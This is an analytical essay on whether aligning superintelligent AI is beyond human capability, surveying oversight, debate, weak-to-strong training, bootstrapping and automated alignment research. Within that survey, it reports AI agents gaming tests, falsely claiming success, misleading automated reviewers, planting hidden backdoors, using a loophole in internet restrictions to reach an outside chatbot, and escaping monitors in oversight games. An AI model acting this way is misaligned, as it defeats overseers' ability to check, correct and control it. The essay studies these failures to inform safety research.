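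1. Suppose a program called Harm can tell, for any program and any input, whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any harmless program T and any input I, and write a new program that runs T on I and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if T stops. By judging whether it is harmful, Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which nothing can do.

The proof is sound, but it shows only that no test gives the right answer for every possible program. Many programs are easy to judge, such as one that prints a greeting and stops. Builders don't need a test that works for every program, because they choose which program to run and can refuse to run anything they cannot show to be safe.

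In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a much wider claim. He draws on many fields to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI. One of his arguments is the paradox that an AI ordered to disobey fails to carry out the order whether it obeys or not. This shows that no agent, including a human butler, can follow every possible order, but it does not show that the agent is unsafe.

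He also argues that people cannot predict exactly what a smarter system will do. This argument could support the hypothesis, since it applies more to weak minds than to strong ones. If aligning a system required predicting its every move, T would be about as high as the system's own intelligence. But people can know some things about a system without predicting its moves. For example, they know that a strong chess program will beat a beginner, even though they can't predict which moves it will make. People might also be able to learn what they want to know about an AI's motives without predicting its every move.

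*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Aran Nayebi, 2025) models alignment as a group of N agents, some human and some not, who must agree on M objectives to within a margin ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Nayebi proves that the information they have to exchange in the worst case grows with both M and N, however rational the agents are and however much computing power they have. Trying to encode all human values is therefore hopeless, so he recommends agreeing on a shorter list.

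Nayebi also shows that when the number of possible situations is huge, any finite sample will miss some rare and harmful ones. If one situation in a million is disastrous, someone who tests 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of finding a disastrous one. He suggests concentrating oversight on the cases that matter most for safety. A more intelligent overseer could better guess which cases those are, but when testing at random it would need as many samples as anyone else. His paper also includes procedures by which the agents reach agreement, so it does not show that alignment is impossible.

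*General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment* summarises a 2025 paper that argues that a generally intelligent system must be able to explore and form its own goals, and that divergence from human norms follows logically from this. If that is right, nobody can robustly align a general intelligence, however clever they are.

Results like these don't support a threshold just above human intelligence, though people sometimes cite them as reasons to think that alignment is too hard for humans. The halting problem is unsolvable at any level of intelligence, so if alignment required solving it, T would not exist and waiting for a better mind would be pointless.

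A problem could require more computation than people can manage but not more than a machine can, though if the work grows exponentially with the problem's size, this is true only for a narrow range of sizes. Suppose a problem with n parts takes 2ⁿ steps, and civilisation can manage 80 parts. A mind with a million times as much computing power could manage about 100, so the extra power would make the difference only if alignment had between 81 and 100 parts. People could solve a smaller problem themselves, and the machine would also fail at a larger one. The machine could do better by finding a shortcut, but then its advantage would come from the shortcut, and the bound on brute-force work would not show whether humans could have found it.

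Supporting the hypothesis would take a different kind of theorem, and nobody has proved one. Such a theorem might show that some necessary step in alignment requires one mind to hold more interacting ideas at once than any human can, even with narrow tools, and that people could build a mind that holds enough.

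## Could people check a solution they could not find?

If alignment takes more intelligence than human civilisation has, people might still get the solution from a smarter system they do not trust, as long as they could tell a right answer from a wrong one. Good's machine had to be docile enough to explain honestly how to control it, but people would not need to rely on its honesty if they could check the explanation themselves.

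Take C = 100 and T = 130 again, and suppose that checking a solution requires a capability of 90. A helper at 140 might propose ten solutions, nine of them wrong, and people could reject those nine. The hypothesis would still be true, but that would do little harm. Now suppose that checking requires 115. Checking is still easier than finding, but people can do neither, so they have to trust the helper.

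Even perfect checking protects people only from bad answers. A helper above the danger level D could still escape before anyone used its solution. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic, saying in *AGI Ruin* that no AI output that people could check would be powerful enough to save the world.

### Easy and hard cases

Factoring is the standard example of a problem whose solution is hard to find but easy to check. If someone multiplies two prime numbers of a thousand digits each and publishes only the product, nobody can in practice recover the primes. But anyone who is shown the primes can check them in a split second by multiplying them, as Cook (2024) explains in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a more everyday example, Sudoku.

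A chess move is harder to check. When a grandmaster gives up a rook for no visible reason, a club player cannot tell a brilliant sacrifice from a blunder without seeing what the grandmaster saw. Otherwise, the club player has to wait until the game ends to see who wins.

Some answers are dangerous to test. Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) discusses an imagined AI that designs a drug. The AI can predict in detail how chemicals affect the body but cannot explain its predictions. Without human trials, nobody can tell whether the drug is safe, and even trials would miss side effects that take decades to appear. A full trial of an alignment solution would mean building the superintelligence and seeing what it does, and if the solution were wrong, there might be no chance to try another.

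Alignment research includes both kinds of work, and *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* stresses that some parts are easier to evaluate than others. People can rerun an experiment to see whether they get the same numbers. But they can only forecast whether the result will hold for a much more capable system, and the people judging that forecast are in the club player's position.

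### Seven hundred manuscripts

Mathematics shows how far checking can go. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely produced, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and most results used about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro does in three hours of thinking.

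Many of the proofs came with versions in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes the proof as code, and a fairly small program confirms that each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. This check requires no cleverness and doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. It can also take much less time than finding the proof. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to produce its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, and 17 more to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

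However, only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), so people had to check the rest by reading them. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One had a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI revised fourteen others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

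Human reviewers could not keep up. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

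A proof that passes the Lean checker proves its theorem even if no one can understand it. OpenAI released ten results with complete Lean proofs in August, according to Quartz (2026). So people can already accept some answers from a system whose reasoning they cannot follow, and the system's motives hardly matter for those answers.

### What would the theorem say?

The checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to make sure it is the statement they wanted. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, because those numbers include no negatives. A mathematician who forgets this can write a formal statement that doesn't mean what they intended and may be trivially true. This risk is manageable for a famous conjecture, because the statement often takes only a few lines and many experts know what it should mean.

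Nobody has such a statement for a safe AI. People would like a proof that the system never deceives its operators, but to state that formally, they would have to define deception as a property of billions of numbers, or of the system's behaviour in a mathematical model of the world that includes the operators and their beliefs. They could easily state, and perhaps prove, that a network's outputs always lie between 0 and 1, but people would learn nothing about its motives from that.

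An untrusted helper could write the definition too, but people would then have to check it for omissions themselves, because a proof checker can't. So a prover much cleverer than civilisation would remove the need for trust only if people could already define what they want and needed just a proof that some design achieves it.

### Leike against Wentworth

In a 2022 post, Leike, then at OpenAI, made the best-known case that people could check alignment research done by AI. He argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many fields, probably including alignment. For example, buyers can compare smartphones they could never build, and employers spend much less time judging their staff than the staff spend working. He also pointed out that bad products flood the market where buyers cannot judge quality, as with nutritional supplements.

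His most relevant evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes more than a thousand hours, while four reviews might take twelve hours in total. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. Even two committees choosing at random would agree about 63% of the time if each accepted about a quarter of papers, which is roughly the conference's usual rate. Agreement also does not show that the reviewers were right, since they may all have the same blind spots.

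Another of Leike's arguments is harder to answer. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, even a human researcher who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, denies that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. His counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that halts, for instance by leaving out loops, but no general test can tell whether any given program halts. He thinks checking seems easier because people mostly study, buy and delegate things they can check, and so rarely encounter things they can't. People may also miss faults in a refrigerator or keyboard and go on believing that such things are easy to judge.

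The usual reply is that people can refuse any program that doesn't obviously halt. Wentworth answers that a clever adversary will look for a program that seems certain to halt but doesn't. He says peer review is easier than writing a paper because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one flaw meant a death sentence.

Much of the dispute is about what people have to verify. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that people struggle to find all the bugs in a large program, but can confirm a bug much more easily once an AI has pointed it out. That seems right, but confirming a particular flaw is different from confirming that none are left. If reviewers catch each serious flaw 95% of the time and a plan has twenty, they will catch all of them only about 36% of the time. That would be a very good review for most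 software, because users report the remaining bugs, but it could be disastrous for the first superintelligence.

Leike accepts part of this, warning that flaws are much harder to spot when someone has hidden them on purpose. For example, a malicious AI could plant a weakness in another model just by controlling the random numbers used to train it, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would see nothing wrong with the code. If the reviewer is also afraid to run the code, writing a new version from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw.

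If people could build from Yudkowsky's imagined textbook from the future, they must be able to understand ideas that would have taken them a century to find. But they would trust the people who wrote that book. If an untrusted AI had written it and changed one page, they would also have to find the change.

### Errors that nobody put there

Checking can fail even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. They consider a programme in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research. The programme ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next AI is not scheming (secretly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). This assessment could take the form of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system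 is safe enough to train or use.

Bowkis and colleagues look at how such a programme could produce research that seems convincing but contains errors nobody notices, leading people to release a misaligned AI. They leave aside the possibility that the agents sabotage the programme, and the possibility that it fails to find a solution, which people would at least know about.

They divide research tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has a clear test of success. A fuzzy task has no such test, although people may still judge it well. For example, people can easily recognise a bus in an image, even though it is hard to define what makes an image show one. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and science has many of these. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed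 that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley and then Einstein's theory.

Physics recovered from bad ideas because experiments tested them. People who improve AI capabilities can also test their ideas by training a model, measuring its score and trying again. Alignment researchers cannot safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and count how often it does. They have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty, probes of a network's internal activity and weaker models trained to misbehave. Someone must then decide what the proxies imply about the advanced AI, which is one of the dangerous fuzzy tasks.

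Another is adding up the evidence. Suppose people start out thinking there is a 50% chance that an AI is scheming. Ten research papers then each report a reassuring result, which a scheming AI would have produced only half the time. If the ten results are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is false. Suppose also that if it is false, even a scheming AI would have produced all ten reassuring results. Then the chance of scheming is about 9%, roughly ninety times higher, although nobody made a mistake in any of the papers.

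These figures are only illustrative, but the paper describes the same problem. AI agents with the same weights and training data will tend to share blind spots, and so will their human reviewers. Groups of papers can have hidden dependencies even when no two papers are visibly related. Dependencies can also appear suddenly, for instance if a new model learns to manipulate its own training and every paper that had ruled this out fails at once. People could simplify the calculation by asking an agent to pick out a few key papers, but then they would have to trust the agent's choice.

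Human research has all these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse in AI research, mainly because developers train AI on human approval, which removes the errors people notice but leaves the ones they don't. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no human would make them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. The large number of papers also leaves reviewers less time for each one. Eventually, the arguments may use concepts that people cannot follow at all.

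Some of this is already happening. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Researchers can still catch many such errors fairly easily, and impossible tasks are an extreme case. The paper does not measure whether AI alignment research contains more hidden errors than human research, so its claim about this is plausible but rests on argument.

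The argument matters for the hypothesis because it concerns judgements that people would have to make themselves. An AI capable of solving alignment might produce a correct solution along with a thousand pages of evidence, and people might be no better at weighing that evidence than at finding the solution. Even intelligent people could fail in this way, as scientists often have in other tasks.

### Help for the judge

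Scalable oversight methods let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system, usually with help from other AIs. One simple form gives the judge an AI critic. Leike reports an experiment in which people helped by a model found 50% more flaws than people working alone, even though the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for humans.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more ambitious method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It works like this:

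1. A person asks a question that is too hard to answer or check directly.
2. Two AIs defend opposing answers and take turns to speak.
3. Each looks for the weakest point in the other's argument, and they narrow the dispute until it turns on something the judge can decide.
4. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the AI that won.

Suppose an argument for a safety plan has two hundred steps and step 143 is wrong. The judge might never find the error alone, but the opposing AI has an incentive to point it out, and the judge then has to check only that step. If this works, lying becomes a losing strategy because an equally clever opponent will expose it.

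Irving and his co-authors tested debate on handwritten digits. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels of each picture. It named the right digit about 59% of the time when the pixels were random and about 89% of the time when two debating programs chose them. In theory, a judge limited to quick calculations can check answers to problems in NP on its own, but with two perfect debaters it could settle every question in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class.

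Some false arguments are hard for real, imperfect debaters to expose. Suppose one AI claims that a huge number is prime. A quick statistical test may show its opponent that the number is not prime without revealing a divisor, and finding one may be impossible in practice. Leike answers that people can understand why such tests work, so the opponent could show them the test. He is more worried about cases where an AI has a reliable intuition but no evidence it can show. In those cases he would throw out the AI's work, and people would have to do the task themselves or use a less efficient method.

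Rejecting everything the AI cannot explain is a sensible rule if people have another way to solve alignment, but under the hypothesis they don't. If the only correct solution relies on something the AI can recognize but cannot explain, the rule excludes that solution too. This is still better than accepting a wrong solution, but the AI will not have helped people solve alignment.

Irving's paper with Bowkis identifies two further difficulties. First, breaking up a fuzzy question leaves smaller questions that may still be fuzzy, such as how much people can learn about a new model from a particular experiment. This is useful as long as the smaller questions are easier to judge, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. Second, existing methods can't combine the answers well when their uncertainties are correlated. Debate suits proofs because a single wrong step can refute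 them, but a safety assessment can be far too confident without containing a wrong step.

### How wide a gap can oversight cross?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight weakens as the gap in capability grows. They had language models play four games in which a Houdini tries to escape oversight and a Guard tries to stop it. Each model got an Elo score in each role, as chess players do. If the Guard's score is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

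p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard has a 50% chance of winning against a Houdini with an equal score, and about a 9% chance if the Houdini is 400 points ahead. To measure general capability, the researchers used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They then fitted lines to show how skill in each role rises with general capability, and used them to estimate how well a Guard would do against a Houdini whose general score was 400 points higher.

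| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the hidden killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate gave the judge almost no help. Its figure is the highest, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. These figures already allow for oversight through intermediate models wherever that improves the odds. As the gap widens, the estimates generally get worse, and debate levels off near 50%.

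These odds are too poor for anything important, but they can't be applied directly to people supervising a superintelligence. The models were role-playing deception because their prompts told them to, and humans could often easily see the hidden faults in the code. The differences between the games may be more informative. In debate, being more capable helped judges but not debaters, which is what an overseer would want. In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers succeeded more often, but mainly because more of their programs worked. Their working backdoors were no better at fooling the Guard.

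Engels and colleagues also allow for tasks where extra intelligence eventually stops helping. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is much more intelligent. If the hypothesis is true, people should hope that checking a solution is a task like this. Checking a Lean proof is close to this ideal, because a more intelligent prover is no better at getting a false step accepted unless the checker has a bug. Judging whether ten correlated experiments show that an AI is safe is probably far from it.

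### A weak teacher and a strong pupil

People might not need to judge every answer if a strong AI could learn to answer correctly from a weaker model that is often wrong. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They had a small model label examples, then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. If the larger model only copied the small one, it would perform no better.

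The pupil usually did better than its teacher. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the teacher and a pupil trained on correct answers this training closed. If the teacher gets 60% right, a pupil trained on correct answers gets 90%, and a pupil trained on the teacher's answers gets 80%, the training has closed two thirds of the gap. With a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 and a change in training that encouraged the pupil to trust its own confident answers, GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to how companies train their models.

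This was an encouraging first result, and by 2026 AI agents were working to raise the score. But Burns and his colleagues could calculate the score only because they knew the correct answers. If no human can mark a task, nobody knows how well a superhuman pupil would have done with correct labels. The pupil might also learn to predict its teacher's errors, since people's errors follow patterns that a very capable model could easily learn.

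Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing such methods on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, or on finished research that is too recent for the model to have seen. Non-experts, helped by AI, would stand in for humanity, and the experts would know whether they were right. If non-experts could reliably reach the right verdict in many fields, that would be good evidence that people can check work they could not have done. But every such test uses a question that some human can answer, and no human could solve alignment if the hypothesis is true.

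## Using each generation of AI to align the next

If people can neither solve alignment nor reliably check a superintelligence's solution, they might still get there in stages. In bootstrapping, they first align an AI only slightly more capable than the ones they already understand, and then use it to help align the next. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. System N, working with people, researches how to align system N+1, which will be somewhat more capable.
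2. The developer trains system N+1 using what they found.
3. People and system N assess whether the new system is safe enough to rely on.
4. If it passes, system N+1 takes over the research and the procedure starts again. If it fails, the developer fixes it or stops.

This approach is attractive because no researcher, human or AI, has to align a system much more intelligent than itself, even though the final system is far more intelligent than any human.

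### When a system can align its successor

T has so far been a single number, the capability needed to align the first superintelligence. A chain of systems needs a T for every link. Let T(x) be the least capability with which anyone can align a system of capability x. Like C and D, this function doesn't come from the literature. The chain works only if every system is at least as capable as the research on its successor requires:

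xₙ ≥ T(xₙ₊₁)

In the desperate-looking case from earlier, C = 100, D = 120 and T = 130. If aligning any system takes nine tenths of that system's capability, so that T(x) = 0.9x, then the first superintelligence, which takes 130 to align, has a capability of about 144.

| System to align | Capability needed | Who does the research |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 99 | People with narrow AI, at 100 |
| 120 | 108 | The system at 110 |
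| 130 | 117 | The system at 120 |
| 144 | 130 | The system at 130 |

The hypothesis is true in this example, because people could not have aligned the last system themselves. Bootstrapping still works, so the hypothesis alone doesn't rule out the plan. But the systems from 120 upwards are at or above the danger level, and if one of them is misaligned, nobody can correct it.

Now suppose that systems at 115 and above are so good at hiding their motives that aligning one takes five points more than its own capability. People can still align the system at 110, and that system can align one at 114. But aligning a system at 115 takes one at 120, and if more capable systems are never easier to align, everything beyond 115 needs at least 120 as well. The developer can't get past 115 with steps of any size, whether five points or a hundredth of a point, because the only systems capable of doing the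 research are themselves above 115 and haven't been aligned. This is true even if T(x) falls back below x at some higher level.

Whether such a gap exists is an open question. A mind might have to understand itself almost completely to align another like it, which would put T(x) at or above x. But a million copies of a system at 114, working for years, might do what one copy could not, at least on problems that can be split into parts. People could also run an unaligned system at 118 under guard and use only the proposals they can check. Or a training method might keep working on more capable systems for reasons nobody understands, in which case the developer would cross the gap without knowing it was there.

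### How the risk adds up

Even a chain without a gap can fail because small risks accumulate. If each link independently has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that all links in a ten-link chain go well is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% per link, it is about 90%.

Halving the size of the steps makes the process safer only if it cuts the risk at each step by more than half. Twenty steps with a 97.5% chance of success each also have about a 60% chance of all succeeding.

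These calculations are too pessimistic if the links tend to succeed or fail together, for example because they all rely on one theory of how training shapes motives. Then ten links could be nearly as safe as one. Failures below the danger level may also be repairable. If six of the ten links are below it and the developer catches and fixes every failure there, only the other four affect the overall odds, and 95% per link gives about 81%. But the developer may miss some failures, because AI-made research can contain errors that neither people nor the AI detect.

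The odds may also change from link to link. A new generation of AI could have a kind of fault that its predecessor had no opportunity to show, so the predecessor's good record would be little guide. Early steam engines had a similar gap in their record. Steam pumps stand still, so their builders never had to think about brakes. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot put a steam engine on wheels, and according to legend it ran into a wall.

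Faults can also pass from one generation to the next. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* compares this to the telephone game, in which "check your work carefully" might become "make your work look carefully checked" after a few generations. This can happen without any system having harmful goals. The problem could be much worse if a system did have them, since it could shape its successor's training and sabotage the tests meant to catch the result. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, call this a "misalignment cycle", in which each misaligned generation is more capable than the last.

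### The plans

Leike proposed a version of bootstrapping in *A Minimal Viable Product for Alignment* (2022). People would only have to build a system that is aligned enough, and good enough at alignment research, to help them align more capable ones, rather than find a method that works for arbitrarily capable AI.

OpenAI adopted the idea in July 2023. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, started a Superalignment team, and the company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. They wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run many copies of it. OpenAI dissolved the team after Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike complained that the team had struggled to get computing power and that the company had put products ahead of safety. The team had not made enough progress for its end to be evidence for or against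 the plan.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked with the team, described what he saw as the default plan in the *IIIc. Superalignment* chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He comes very close to stating the hypothesis when he writes, "There's no way we'll manage to solve alignment for true superintelligence directly". He is still optimistic, because he expects people to align the first somewhat superhuman systems with methods that already exist in early form, such as scalable oversight and lie detectors that read a network's internal activity. He compares this to a smart high-school student supervising someone with a doctorate, and aligning a true superintelligence to a first-grader attempting the same task. Once the first systems are aligned, he expects millions of automated researchers to solve the rest of the problem.

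Two essays from 2025 develop the plan further. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, Carlsmith suggests automating empirical alignment research first, because it is easier to judge. Successful empirical research might then make it safer to automate the rest. Josh Clymer's *How Might We Safely Pass the Buck to AI?* focuses on the handover, when AI systems take main responsibility for alignment research. Clymer wants human safety researchers to make themselves obsolete safely, which would require showing that their AI replacements are as capable and trustworthy as they are. The replacements would then deal with superintelligence.

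In all these plans, people have to align a system at roughly their own level. That is a much smaller task than aligning a superintelligence, and Leike, now at Anthropic, calls it "much easier". The plans then work only if T(x) stays below x from that level up to superintelligence. Nobody has measured T(x), and the main evidence that it stays below x is that people have made present systems behave fairly well.

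### How far the handover has gone

Pistillo and colleagues describe a handover that is already well under way, but it covers all AI research and development, not just alignment research. They divide it into doing the work, reviewing the work and making the decisions.

By November 2026, Claude models were writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. AI agents also do most of the reviewing. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from the monitors' flag rate that the platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read at most about one in a million.

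People still decide the broad direction of research and approve large training runs and releases. But according to Anthropic, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general request while people supervise and approve.

Companies have a strong reason to automate the human work that remains. If AI makes nine tenths of a process instantaneous, the remaining tenth, done by people, limits the total speed-up to a factor of ten. Halving the human share doubles that limit to twenty, so each further piece of human work a company removes raises the limit by more than the one before. Anthropic has found that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person.

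Keeping a person in charge of the final decision may not preserve much human judgement. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people made research decisions with the help of an AI agent whose makers had secretly told it to favour one option. The participants chose that option 86% of the time. In a bootstrapping chain, system N would advise people on whether to trust system N+1, so if system N is misaligned, requiring human approval of the assessment will not help much.

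Slow human responses are another weakness. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, an agent used a loophole in its internet restrictions to reach an outside chatbot. The company's monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run for another two and a half hours.

### Objections about timing

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, wants AI to help with safety research, but in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* he doubts that an AI scientist will solve alignment before anyone deploys powerful agents. AI skills develop unevenly, and many companies in many countries are competing to use them. So he expects no clear gap between the first expert AI researcher and the widespread use of agents where mistakes are serious, and he expects AI to be deeply embedded in society by the time a superhuman AI safety researcher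 exists.

He adds that good ideas take time to put into practice. Researchers found weaknesses in MD5, a method of checking that nobody has altered a file, in 1996. Practical attacks followed in 2004, and many systems were still using it in 2020. Barak would therefore always spend a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power on safety, rather than use AI for safety first and everything else later.

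This is a good reason not to expect an interval to appear by itself. It is a weaker objection to a deliberate interval, such as the pause that *AI 2040* proposes, and it doesn't show that bootstrapping would fail if people had the time. Events in 2026 mostly support Barak, since companies were already using agents widely while those agents were still poor at open-ended research.

Aschenbrenner worries that later generations of AI will come too quickly. Once AI automates AI research, he thinks going from roughly human-level systems to vastly superhuman ones could take less than a year. Methods that worked on the early systems would stop working within months, just as failures went from embarrassing to catastrophic. The final systems might also be built quite differently. Current models do much of their reasoning in written English, which lets people catch bad plans, but he expects later ones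 to reason in an internal form that nobody can read.

He imagines a developer who catches a system misbehaving in a test and adjusts the training until the misbehaviour stops. The developer's automated researchers report that the measurements look fine, but nobody quite understands why, and a rival is close behind. He wants companies to take the decision to build the next generation as seriously as a decision to launch a military operation, but in 2024 he saw none on track to do so.

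AI may already be speeding up AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the company's pace of development due to AI. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, METR estimated in November that research had accelerated by about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. The danger is that alignment research speeds up less than other AI research, because a developer can measure a new model's skill in hours but may need months to find out how it behaves unsupervised.

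MIRI's objection, that any AI able to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, applies even if there is plenty of time. On that view, T(x) is already high for fairly modest systems, and people could not align the first AI capable enough to help. Current models seem to count against this, because their developers have improved their behaviour without any deep theory, but MIRI can answer that these models are too weak to test the claim. A better test would be a system that could do original alignment research but was still weak enough for people to study, and several groups have tried to find out how close current AI is to that.

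### What automated researchers can do

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules). For each fault, five copies of Opus worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, trained the model for about half an hour at a time and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. They could also read each other's results.

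Each method's score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the possible improvement it achieved. A method that achieved 60% on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero, so the agents had to find changes that helped on every benchmark. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

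For comparison, 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, proposed methods for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison wasn't fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the automated result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, so some of its lead was luck. More strikingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

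The experiment closest to bootstrapping used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet on a general index (158 to 156). Sonnet could only write training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and brought the early Opus to 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

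So a model can usefully help align a slightly stronger one. But the early version had already had some training on alignment-relevant data, and people had chosen the faults and supplied the audit. In effect, the experiment showed that T(158) is no higher than 156 for ten faults that people already knew how to measure.

"Well-characterised" excludes most of what makes the hypothesis plausible: faults too new or too rare for anyone to have written a benchmark, and questions on which people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive prolonged training on other tasks. They warn that some faults may appear only when a system works for days on end. An agent that gets a score every half hour can try hundreds of ideas in a week, but it could try very few if each test took a week.

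The agents also relied heavily on existing human ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods followed one approach from the literature, and 95% of those for power-seeking used another. When the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the agents found some that the judge rated as more original than the human proposals. On the separate audit, the novel method did much better for power-seeking and worse for sycophancy. This is some evidence that the agents can go beyond existing approaches, though they were still trying to raise a score that someone else had defined.

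Monitors caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight attempts, agents tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve their plans. None of the cheats became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

An earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), by Jiaxin Wen, Liang Qiu and colleagues, had agents work on training a strong model with a weaker model's supervision. The study reported that the agents did better than a limited human baseline. This problem is more central to alignment than sycophancy, but the agents again had a score to improve.

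Agents do much worse when they have no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to an agent running Opus 4.8, the model that had done so well for Chen and colleagues. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resembles what a model was trained on. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if for NeurIPS.

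They gave one paper a two and the other a one, on a scale of one to six. The agent had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had started with ideas much like the authors' own. But it dropped its best ideas after small, weak tests. In the study of personas, it had planned around 40 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected its drafts, and it responded by adding caveats when it should have started over. It left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

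Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed similarly, but companies have released stronger models since. Still, the contrast with Chen's experiment is informative because both used the same model. It beat experienced researchers within a day when it was given a score, but without one it could not distinguish a dead end from a setback. If alignment needs a new way of thinking, as the strong form of the hypothesis suggests, research without a score matters more.

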